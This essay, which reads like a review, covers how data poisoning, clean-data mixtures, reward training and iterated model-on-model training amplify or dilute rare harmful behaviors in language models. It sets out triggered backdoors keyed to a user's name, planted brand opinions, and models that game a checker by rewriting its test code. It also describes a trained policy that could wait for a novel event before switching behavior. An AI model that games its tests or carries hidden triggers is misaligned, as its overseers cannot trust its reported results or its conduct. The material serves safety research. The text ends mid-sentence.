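Researchers instructed a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier experiments with misaligned models had shown that a model can pass on traits through numbers. A second copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

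Longer training doesn't explain the change. A model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required still never answered in German. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4 percent of answers.

The rate also rose and then fell as the share of poisoned data increased. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, it was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate peaked when 35 percent were poisoned and was only 36.7 percent when 30 percent were, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact peak.

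Clarke and colleagues found similar effects in three other experiments:

- **Old bird names.** Models learned to answer Michael with bird names that were in use in 1838 but have since disappeared. The clean examples gave other users names that are still in use. The question was whether the model would adopt a 19th-century outlook on unrelated topics when talking to Michael.
- **Reward hacking.** The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the scoring rule of a small task, under an inoculation prompt. The clean examples were honest attempts at similar tasks under a normal prompt.
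- **Handwritten digits.** An image classifier learned to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a white patch in one corner. The researchers then put the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training.

| Experiment | Trigger's effect, poisoned data only | Trigger's effect, with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | 72% |
| 19th-century outlook (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
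| Misconduct after reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Patched digits labeled as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The reward-hacking result is the most relevant to safety, and also the smallest. The untrained model already misbehaved in 4.3 percent of its answers, and training on the mixture raised this to 15.7 percent. But because the total was fixed at 970 examples, the mixture contained only 194 poisoned ones, and it still caused more misbehavior than training on 970 poisoned examples.

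The bird-name figures are probably too high. An AI judge scored the answers, and a person who checked 220 that it had counted as 19th-century in outlook found a coherent 19th-century outlook in only 55.5 percent. In the digit experiment, the poisoned data was harmful with or without clean data, since the patch almost always caused digits 0 through 4 to be classified as 7. Clean data made the trigger work on other digits too.

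### Is it the task or the trigger?

Every poisoned list had two features, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael. A model trained only on poisoned lists can't learn which feature goes with the trait. Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a simple form of regression, a method for estimating how much each possible cause contributes to an outcome.

Let u be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and v the part that it attributes to the trigger. A poisoned example shows the full trait, so u + v should be 1. A clean example has the task but not the trigger, and shows no trait, so u should be 0. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model chooses u and v to minimize

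n_p(1 − u − v)² + n_c·u² + a·u² + c·v²

The first two terms are the errors on poisoned and clean examples. The last two penalize changes to the original model. The constant c is much larger than a because the trigger is only a name, whereas the task determines nearly everything about the prompt and the answer. Attributing the trait to the task therefore takes a smaller change to the model.

Setting the slopes with respect to u and v to zero gives

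u / v = c / (a + n_c)

v = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)]

The table uses the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task, u | Attributed to the trigger, v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

With no clean data, the model learns the trait almost completely but ties it to number lists. The test questions are ordinary conversation, so the trait doesn't appear and the model seems unharmed. Clean lists show that the task can occur without the trait, so only the name can explain when the trait appears.

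Measurements inside the German-answering models fit this account. Training on poisoned lists alone shifted the model's internal activity slightly toward German for every user. Training on the mixture shifted it about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for users with other names.

As the amount of clean data n_c grows, the formula's value for v approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This resembles the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining, where ordinary text always provides plenty of contrast. The connection is a conjecture, because the constants would differ in pretraining and Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning of two small language models and the image classifier.

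### The limits of the effect

Clean data strengthened the trigger only under certain conditions, one of which was that a trigger existed. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every list, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the German rate to zero. In the regression, the effect of resemblance amounts to multiplying n_c by a number q, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated data. Reward hacking did not require as close a match. Misconduct was 15.7 percent with closely matched tasks, 9.7 percent with general instructions and 6.0 percent with math problems.

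Finally, there had to be enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect and 500 had a modest one. The formula predicts a gradual version of this threshold. With 100 poisoned examples, v can't exceed 0.06 however much clean data there is.

Even when the number of poisoned lists exceeds the minimum, adding enough clean lists can suppress the behavior. With 500 poisoned lists, each run's highest German rate was 16 percent among 50,000 clean lists, but 0 to 2 percent among 200,000. Training software processes examples in small batches, and with 200,000 clean lists, most batches contained no poisoned ones. The regression has no batches, so it can't predict this decline. It also can't explain why Gemma, another small model, learned the German trigger from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones.

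The effect also disappears when the bad data can cause misbehavior by itself. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave broadly. When they added a trigger to the bad advice and mixed in clean data, the model misbehaved only on prompts with the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern.

### A separate frequency for each context

Boyd and Richerson's equations follow a single frequency, p, for a whole population. A network learns something closer to a separate frequency for each context. If context k makes up a share w_k of the pool and the harm has frequency p_k within it, the overall frequency is the weighted average

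p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

If the ten reckless answers are the only ones about old houses, the shortcut appears in every answer about old houses and in no others. If the company's 9,900 extra careful answers are all about newer houses, they lower the shortcut's overall frequency but leave its frequency for old houses at 1. Ninety careful answers about old houses would lower that frequency to 0.10, so they would help someone with an old house more than the 9,900 do.

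The original equations can still be useful if we apply them separately to each context, treating it as a subpopulation. Unbiased transmission preserves each p_k, and conformity's threshold of one half applies within each context, as it did for the dimmer switches.

Assuming that models learn a separate frequency for each kind of task improves several predictions. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 normal examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples all belonged to one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and inserted a chosen detail, such as a particular year. If models learned a single frequency, the detail would appear in about 1 percent of answers to every kind of request, whereas with separate frequencies it would appear in all the poems and nowhere else. In the most vulnerable case, it appeared in 91.5 percent of poems,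 and the average rate on other tasks was about 0.5 percent.

The improved prediction is still too high in most cases, since the average for poems across all models and settings was 38.8 percent. Ten examples were often too few to teach the behavior fully.

Separate frequencies also explain why the share of insecure code mattered so little for GPT-4o. All the examples that looked like code were bad in both mixtures, so cutting the share from 90 to 20 percent reduced misconduct under the code-like prompt only from 25.0 to 22.3 percent. If the overall frequency were decisive, misconduct should have fallen by more than three quarters.

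Treating Michael as a subpopulation does not fully explain Clarke and colleagues' main result. Every list for Michael was poisoned, with or without the clean lists, so the frequency of poisoning in that context was always 1. The subpopulation explanation would therefore predict the same effect in both cases. A biologist studying two islands knows the boundary between the populations, but a network has to learn which differences matter. The regression describes how a network can learn that boundary from clean data.

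### Putting clean data in the right place

If harmful behavior persists because the training data lacks a contrast, developers could add one. Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this in *ContextLift* with bad advice about computer security, law and medicine. They copied sentences in which users described their situation, such as being overwhelmed by security alerts, and attached them to unrelated, harmless questions with good answers. The training data then paired the same situations with good behavior.

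They compared this method with adding the same amount of general safety data. The ranges cover the three fields, for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | Misconduct on ordinary questions | Same, after a sentence from the field | Bad advice when asked about the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 34–38% | 63–75% | 91–98% |
| With general safety data | 2–6% | 19–58% | 94–99% |
| With copied situations | 1–6% | 3–13% | 93–99% |

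General safety data nearly eliminated the misconduct that a standard test would measure. But one sentence about the user's medical situation brought misconduct back to 58 percent. Using copied situations reduced that to 13 percent without more data and without anyone identifying the harmful examples.

Repeating safety examples without an added sentence didn't help. Adding sentences from everyday conversations unrelated to the three fields achieved about three quarters of the improvement. The field itself was the main trigger for the misconduct, rather than personal situations in general. After training with general safety data, a sentence about an everyday situation led to misconduct in only 1 to 2 percent of answers from the security and legal models, though in 12 percent from the medical one. Examples of good behavior after other situations still weakened the field's effect.

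Copied situations hardly changed the advice within each field (the last column), because none of the added data showed good advice about security, law or medicine. In the old-house example, a careful answer about painting might stop the recklessness from spreading there, but it wouldn't correct the advice about wiring.

The subpopulation account fits these results only if requests for advice about a field and passing mentions of it count as separate contexts. This flexibility is a weakness, because after an experiment a researcher can nearly always choose contexts that make the frequencies fit. The account makes a prediction only if the researcher chooses the contexts in advance, as Mai and Kaczér did when they decided which contrast to add.

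### Behavior that crosses between contexts

What a network learns in one context can also affect its behavior in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on 1,000 examples of advice that was good in its original context. In one set, the advice was for researchers to preserve and share their data. Afterward, the models were much more likely to recommend similar treatment of private data, such as the records of a mobile app's users. The rate of bad answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent.

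No harmful behavior was in the pool at all, so a filter that judged each example separately would have found nothing to remove. A simple migration formula captures part of what happened. If a share m of what a model does in one context comes from a similar context, then

p₁′ = (1 − m)p₁ + m·p₂

Here p₁ is the frequency of the behavior in advice about private data, and p₂ is its frequency in advice about research data. When p₁ is near 0 and p₂ is near 1, the result is roughly m, which would be between 0.12 and 0.31 in these models. This formula only describes the leak, because m depends on the model and the data.

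Bakman and colleagues traced the leak to the models representing questions about research data and private data in much the same way, so training shifted both together. Pushing the two representations apart during training reduced the bad answers in most settings.

In the privacy experiment, up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce the leak, but 50 good answers about private data brought the rate back to its original level. As with the old houses, a few examples from the affected context helped more than thousands from elsewhere. But the affected context can be hard to predict, because little in the training data here pointed to it.

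### What dilution still achieves

Dilution is still useful. In the original experiments on insecure code, GPT-4o misbehaved on about 20 percent of ordinary questions and 65 percent of questions with coding cues. Mixing in helpful conversations reduced the rate on ordinary questions to below 0.4 percent, even when only a tenth of the data was clean. The rate with coding cues also seems to have fallen, to between 22 and 25 percent, although the code-like prompts weren't identical.

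Mai and Kaczér's results support the same conclusion. When bad advice made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data instead of all of it, misconduct after a cue fell from 63–75 percent to 12–22 percent. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of clean data, because the mixtures also contained fewer bad examples in total, and because models trained only on bad advice gave many incoherent answers to prompts with cues, which weren't counted.

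How much dilution helps users depends on what they ask. Suppose 1 percent of requests to an assistant look like code, and GPT-4o misbehaves on 22.3 percent of those and 0.4 percent of the rest. It would then misbehave in about 0.6 percent of all answers, compared with about 20 percent without dilution. If the same model worked only as a coding assistant, it would still misbehave in about 22 percent of its answers, down from 65 percent without dilution.

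The cue also affects whether a tester notices the behavior. In a sample of 1,000 requests to the general assistant, about ten would look like code, and about two of those would get a bad answer. A tester could dismiss two failures in 1,000 as noise unless they sorted the requests by type and saw that both failures were among the ten or so that looked like code.

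## What later training does to rare behaviors

After a model has learned from many demonstrators, fine-tuning on selected examples and training by reward could each remove a rare harmful behavior or make it more common. To tell which happened, researchers need to know how common the behavior was in the original training data, which companies seldom publish.

### One style crowds out the others

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by pretraining its own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. Three of the sources paired math problems with solutions in a recognizable style. TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote as code, OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million in a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million in ordinary English. The researchers then trained the models on grade-school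 word problems, rewarding a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, whatever the style of the solution.

With every mixture, the models came to favor a single style, often before they had gone through the training problems once. The winner was usually the style that had been most accurate after pretraining, but there were exceptions:

- A 150-million-parameter model learned from TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. It began by writing 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style, and ended up writing mostly in the TinyGSM style.
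- With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate. This time the OpenMathInstruct1 style took over, and overall accuracy fell.
- A model with 1 billion parameters learned from all three sources and came to favor English, which had been its rarest style and less accurate than TinyGSM's.

Conformity can't explain the first result, because a style that started at 28 percent overtook one that started at 62 percent. Payoff bias explains it well, but a simple version of it doesn't explain the other two cases. The larger model may have had more room to improve in English, since it ended up more accurate than a smaller model trained on the same mixture. No similar explanation is available for the second case, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of reward training. Even a developer who measured beforehand how common and how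 successful each behavior was couldn't be sure which would come to dominate.

Reward training can also entrench habits that have nothing to do with reward. One model, pretrained only on TinyGSM, at first used both single and double quotation marks around the notes in its code, then settled on one kind, even though the choice makes no difference to the answer.

Two changes to the procedure preserved more variety. When the researchers made the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times as strong, a model that otherwise wrote only TinyGSM code kept some English solutions and reached about the same final accuracy. In the second change, they had a model write 64 solutions to each problem and fine-tuned the original model on the correct ones, instead of using reward directly. This shifted the style only mildly. Keeping only correct answers multiplies the odds of one style over another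 by the ratio of their accuracies, so a style that is right twice as often as the other would go from 28 against 62 to 56 against 62. Reward training repeats this selection hundreds of times, each time starting from the previous result.

### Choosing a method and getting better at it

A model can earn more reward by choosing a better method or by carrying out the same method more accurately. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) separated the two with arithmetic puzzles. Some puzzles gave a starting number and a list of steps and asked for the result, which suits working forward through the steps. Others gave the steps and the result and asked for the starting number, which suits undoing the steps from the end.

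The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 2,048 solved puzzles with two to five steps. The first version's training data had only forward solutions, the second's had only backward ones, and the third's had both, with the direction chosen at random for each puzzle. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on puzzles with six to nine steps.

| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy before reward training | Accuracy after |
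|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both, at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The third version learned to match the method to the puzzle within about 40 training steps, which accounted for most of its gain. It was slower to get better at carrying out the methods, and did so only when the puzzles were harder than those in the fine-tuning data. The other versions never developed the method missing from their fine-tuning data. The backward-only model rose from 39 to 96 percent on the puzzles suited to its method and stayed near 12 percent on the rest.

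Unlike Zhao and colleagues' models, the third version kept both methods. When 90 percent of the training puzzles suited the forward method, it used that method about 90 percent of the time. It kept using the backward method about 10 percent of the time because that was the best choice for the remaining puzzles. A reckless shortcut could persist in the same way if raters rewarded it only in answers about old houses.

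### Cheating that passed the filter

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where reward training made a rare bad behavior dominant. The model is given some numbers and a target, such as 2, 3 and 4 with a target of 20, and has to write an expression that reaches the target, such as (2 + 3) × 4. A short program tests the answer, but the model can edit that program, so it can get the full reward by rewriting the test to accept anything.

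The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues followed common practice and kept only the 15,599 demonstrations that passed the test. Because cheating also passes, about 1.2 percent of these (roughly 190) showed cheating.

After fine-tuning on this data, the models cheated at a rate of nearly zero. Reward training then raised the rate in several of them within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 85 percent of its answers at a temperature of 1. If its rate after fine-tuning was as high as the 1.2 percent in the data, reward training multiplied its odds of cheating by about 470. Some models gave up honest methods that had been working. Cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that gamed the visible tests rose from 3 to 38 percent.

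This model's cheating depended on the roughly 190 bad demonstrations. When the researchers removed them before fine-tuning and repeated the reward training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly, its best result under any condition. With the bad demonstrations included, it cheated by disabling the test, as o4-mini had. A smaller model that discovered cheating without demonstrations changed the target number instead.

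Other models behaved differently. Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after seeing the demonstrations, and two of eight models learned to cheat from reward training alone. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also describes a model that learned to exploit a faulty grader during reward training, with a cheating rate of 49.8 percent.

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed cheating. Models trained on larger shares began cheating earlier. They conclude that the share matters, in contrast to Souly and colleagues' finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents. But the number of cheating demonstrations rose along with the share, from 100 to 400, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

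### When a behavior is too rare to reward

Reward can reinforce only what a model attempts, so a behavior that is rare enough should escape amplification. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models for producing an exact line from a movie.

| Model | Rate before reward training | Rate after |
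|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These models differ in more than their starting rates, but the researchers also changed the starting rate within each model. After fine-tuning had raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate to 14 percent, the same reward training raised it to 98.7 percent. A small amount of fine-tuning data can therefore have a large effect if it makes a behavior just common enough for reward training to reinforce.

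The protection also depends on an all-or-nothing reward. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from 0.48 to nearly 50 percent. On a competition math problem, another model's success rate rose from 3.9 to 10.2 percent when only the final answer counted, but to 92.2 percent with credit for intermediate steps. Li and Liu would call the first kind of change *elicitation*, which makes an accessible behavior more reliable. They reserve *creation* for training that brings new behavior within practical reach.

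Human raters often give partial credit. If they slightly prefer shorter answers with fewer warnings, reward training could move a model toward the shortcut in small steps, even if none of its early answers recommended leaving the power on.

### What survives clean fine-tuning

In these experiments, reward favored the behavior that spread. Many planted behaviors earn no reward in later training, and their survival depends on whether training on other material weakens them.

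In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied opinions that someone might plant in public discussions, such as that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text that included a small amount of such material, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and safety examples. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over a clean model when planted opinions made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens.

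| Parameters | Increase after pretraining (points) | Increase after fine-tuning (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Fine-tuning weakened the opinions most in the larger models, although pretraining had affected all five sizes about equally. With less planted material, the initial effect was smaller, and the largest model kept a slightly larger share of it, 18 to 21 percent. The test used only 20 pairs of statements for each pair of companies, so the order of the two largest models could be due to chance.

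Hu and colleagues found the opposite relation to size, with their triggered behavior surviving best in the largest of their models, which ranged from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The behavior survived clean fine-tuning, training on people's preferences, and reward training. It was rare immediately after pretraining and became much more frequent once clean fine-tuning had taught the models the format of a conversation. Preference and reward training then changed how often it appeared only a little. The researchers counted a prompt as showing the behavior if any of 32 attempts did, so their rates overstate the risk in a single answer.

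The trigger probably explains much of the difference, because clean examples without it barely weaken a triggered behavior. An opinion about two companies has no trigger to shield it from clean examples, although ordinary conversations may seldom mention either company. The studies also measured different things, a modest shift in preference and a complete action, and no experiment has yet compared the two in the same models. For now, a developer can't assume that a larger model will forget either more or less harmful behavior than a smaller one. Misconduct can also persist at a low rate after clean fine-tuning, as it did in the models trained on insecure code.

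### A penalty for being unlike the imitator

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is meant to stop reward training from promoting strange behavior. But the starting model is an imitation of people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to an imitator is a much weaker safeguard than staying close to the people it imitates.

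The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much more probable the new model makes its own behavior than the old model did. If the old model does something with probability q and the new one always does it, the divergence is

ln(1/q)

in units called *nats*. Always taking a shortcut that started at 10 percent costs 2.3 nats. A behavior that started at one in a thousand costs 6.9, and one at one in a million costs 13.8. If q is zero, the cost is infinite and the penalty rules the behavior out.

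If the demonstrators would never do a certain thing, their q for it is zero. But a sample of their behavior can't establish this, so an imitator trained on the sample gives the behavior a small probability, which makes the penalty for it finite. Reward training can then push the imitator toward that behavior.

Cohen and colleagues show how serious this can be with an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that might describe its demonstrators and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program it considers, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so if the second program needs 20 extra bits of instructions, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight however long the imitator has watched. A model trained by reward could wait for the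 event and then switch to the extreme behavior while diverging from the imitator by only about 14 nats. More data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

No real language model is an imitator of this kind, so the researchers looked for a similar weakness in Mixtral, an open model. One copy played a teacher, another played a student, and the teacher earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. They gave the teacher a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation.

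With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Keeping replies empty also left room for many more of them. The teacher used most of the nats at the start, because after a few empty turns from both sides, the original model also gave further empty replies a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher managed to give empty replies only part of the time.

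A budget of 10 nats would allow a model to always do something that the original did about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. Another AI model compared transcripts and rated the original teacher above the 10-nat version 85 percent of the time and above the 20-nat version 89 percent. The experiment supports the claim that simple, unhumanlike behavior can use little of the budget, but it doesn't test the claim about waiting for unprecedented events.

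Their proposed alternative uses the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed, which assigns each action the lowest probability given by any description on its shortlist. Suppose three equally weighted descriptions give an action probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. An ordinary imitator averages them to about 0.004, so always taking the action incurs a penalty of 5.6 nats. The cautious imitator uses 0, which rules the action out. As long as the true description is on the shortlist, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrators themselves.

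This approach requires the model to sometimes ask a person for help, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models. Even a perfect version would leave the penalty for the shortcut at 2.3 nats, because ten of the hundred contractors recommend it. A developer who wants to exclude the shortcut must remove it from the demonstrations or make sure the reward counts against it.

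### Following the reward or following the majority

Reward training usually acts like payoff bias, because a rare behavior can become dominant if it scores well. Fine-tuning on selected examples is closer to unbiased copying from a new pool, and any payoff bias comes from how developers choose the examples. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, cheating got past the filter, stayed rare after fine-tuning, and became common after reward training.

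One form of reward training has the model answer a question several times and rewards the answers that match the most common one, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that this training locks the model into a single answer to each question, often a wrong one if the question is hard. Answers that are much less common than the leading ones at the start almost never become the final answer. When training continued after an answer had reached a 95 percent share, the model didn't switch to another answer on any of 1,792 questions.

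This differs from Boyd and Richerson's equation when two answers start out almost equally common. In the equation, the more common answer always gains, but a vote among a few samples can pick the less common one, and training on that result makes it more likely to win later votes. In one simulation with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30 percent of the time. In a real network, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others, which can give the runner-up a systematic advantage.

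*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of training on harmful requests. When harmful answers were in the minority, they usually became rarer, in one case falling from 36 to 2 percent. In another case, a harmful majority grew from 82 to 94 percent. But in one small model, a harmful majority of 74 percent fell to zero. Khattar and colleagues point out that the vote compared only the endings of answers. Refusals tend to end alike, while harmful answers vary, so refusals could win the vote without being in the majority.

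Once reward training has made a behavior common, a low temperature can make it even more common. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate from 85 to 96 percent. The smaller model that had discovered cheating without demonstrations cheated about 60 percent of the time at either temperature. That would happen if it almost always cheated on some problems and almost never on others, leaving little variation within each problem for a lower temperature to remove.

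## What happens when learners teach the next learners

Boyd and Richerson's models follow a custom through many generations, while training an AI model once is a single step. Training is more like what they modeled when one system's answers become another's training data, either accidentally through web pages or deliberately through synthetic text.

A small bias can decide the outcome when each model learns from the one before it. Suppose a model learns the contractors' answers perfectly but samples at a temperature of 0.8, which raises the shortcut's odds to the power 1.25 (1/0.8). The shortcut then falls from 10 percent of answers to 6 percent. If a second model learns only from those answers and samples at the same temperature, the shortcut falls to 3.1 percent.

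The exponents multiply, so the nth model's odds of recommending the shortcut are the original odds raised to the power 1.25ⁿ. The fifth model recommends it in 0.12 percent of its answers, and the tenth in about one answer in 770 million. A behavior that started at 60 percent would reach 98 percent by the tenth model.

### Where a long chain ends up

*Iterated learning* is learning from the output of someone who learned in the same way. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out the long-run result of a chain of such learners. Each learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It then sees some examples, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks one hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces examples for the next learner.

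Griffiths and Kalish proved that when each learner teaches the next, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain grows, whatever examples the first learner saw. This happens because those examples enter the chain only once, while the prior influences every learner.

For example, suppose learners give the shortcut a prior of 20 percent. Each learner sees one answer from one teacher, and teachers accidentally describe the other method 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner who sees the shortcut adopts it with probability 0.83, and a learner who sees the breaker method adopts the shortcut with probability 0.013. Counting teachers' mistakes, pupils of teachers who use the breaker method switch to the shortcut 5.4 percent of the time, and pupils of teachers who use the shortcut switch away from it 21.5 percent of the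 time. Equal numbers switch in each direction when 20 percent of learners take the shortcut.

| First teachers who take the shortcut | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 15.8% | 19.1% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 17.9% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 34.7% | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The chain therefore amplifies a harmful behavior that is rarer in the pool than in the learners' prior, and dilutes one that is more common. Removing every harmful demonstration from the first pool only delays the result. If the learners' prior for the shortcut were one in a thousand, the same process would almost eliminate it.

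Giving each learner more examples slows the shortcut's approach to a frequency of 20 percent, but it still ends there. The gap halves about every two rounds with one example per learner, and about every 17 rounds with three examples from the same teacher.

Griffiths and Kalish describe a learner's prior as a measure of how much evidence the learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. It can reflect limited memory or the learning method, not just innate beliefs. For a fine-tuned model, the closest equivalent is probably what the model already tended to do after pretraining.

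The theorem requires all learners to share the same prior and learning method, and to know how their teachers produce examples. Each must learn from one teacher, although that teacher can be a random member of a large population. It must also be possible for the hypothesis to change from one learner to the next. If teachers never made mistakes and every example revealed their method, every later learner would use the first learner's method.

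Griffiths and Kalish also warn that selection could disrupt the result. If a filter halved the shortcut's odds after each round in the example above, the shortcut would settle at about 4.5 percent instead of 20 percent. It wouldn't disappear, because some learners would take it up again in every round.

### When learners pick the likeliest explanation

If each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis instead of picking one at random, a slight prior preference can have the same final effect as a strong one. Suppose half of the examples fit both methods equally well, so a learner who sees one of these chooses the method with the higher prior. With the same 5 percent rate of slips, 4.5 percent of learners end up using the shortcut whether its prior is 6 percent or 49 percent. With a prior of 51 percent, 95.5 percent do.

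Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as this second kind of learning. But unlike a learner in the example, a network doesn't have to choose between the careful answer and the reckless one.

Researchers can also use iterated learning to infer a model's prior expectations, as *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes. The model estimates a quantity from an observation, then the researcher draws a new observation from that estimate and has the model estimate again. After many rounds, the estimates should reflect the model's prior, provided that the model samples its estimates instead of always giving the most likely one.

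### Several teachers at once

A chain where each learner has one teacher doesn't show what happens when learners combine examples from many demonstrators. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) let each learner see three examples that could come from different demonstrators. The learners still had to settle on one hypothesis, and Smith found that this made them conformists.

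The population then no longer settled at the prior. In Smith's main case, learners gave one of two behaviors a prior of 60 percent. When each learned from a single teacher, that behavior settled at 60 percent of the population. When each learned from several, that behavior took over if it started above about 45 percent, and otherwise the other one did. A shortcut with the same prior that started at 10 percent would rise to 60 percent with single teachers, but by Smith's equation it would be diluted to about 3 percent with several.

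This protection depends on learners having to choose one behavior. David Burkett and Thomas Griffiths (2010; abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) modeled learners who could acquire several languages from several teachers. When learners expected strongly enough to hear more than one language, the population again came to reflect the learners' prior biases.

A language model is more like these learners than like Smith's, because it can store several behaviors and web text contains many. Having many demonstrators may therefore do little by itself to stop a chain of models from drifting toward what the models already favor.

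### Models that train on model output

Researchers who study repeated training usually ask about lost quality, not harm. *Model collapse* is the deterioration of models that train on text or images from earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two stages of this deterioration, which Shumailov and colleagues distinguished in 2024. A model loses rare cases in early collapse, and in late collapse its output shrinks to a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data.

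*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tested the process on two 7-billion-parameter language models. In every round, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Over ten rounds, rare linguistic forms disappeared before common ones, as iterated learning theory predicts. The pattern of loss closely matched data on how people regularize language.

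Each round started from the same original model, so every learner had the same prior, as Griffiths and Kalish's theorem requires. But the models generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and sampled only from the most likely next tokens, up to a total probability of 95 percent. If a shortcut depended on a single token with a probability of 4 percent, this cutoff would remove it in one round. Some of the loss may therefore come from how the models generated text rather than how they learned.

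The experiment also measured grammar and style, so it supports the dilution of rare harms only indirectly.

### Fresh human data

Collapse is worst when each round replaces all the data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that a loop with no real data eventually produces a single outcome, while a loop that mixes in real data stays safe only if the synthetic share is below a limit that depends on the task. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing clean data with synthetic data reduces collapse in many kinds of statistical model.

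The temperature example shows how this works for a rare harm. Suppose each new pool combines fresh answers from contractors, 10 percent of them reckless, with answers that the previous model wrote at a temperature of 0.8. These are the rates at which the shortcut settles:

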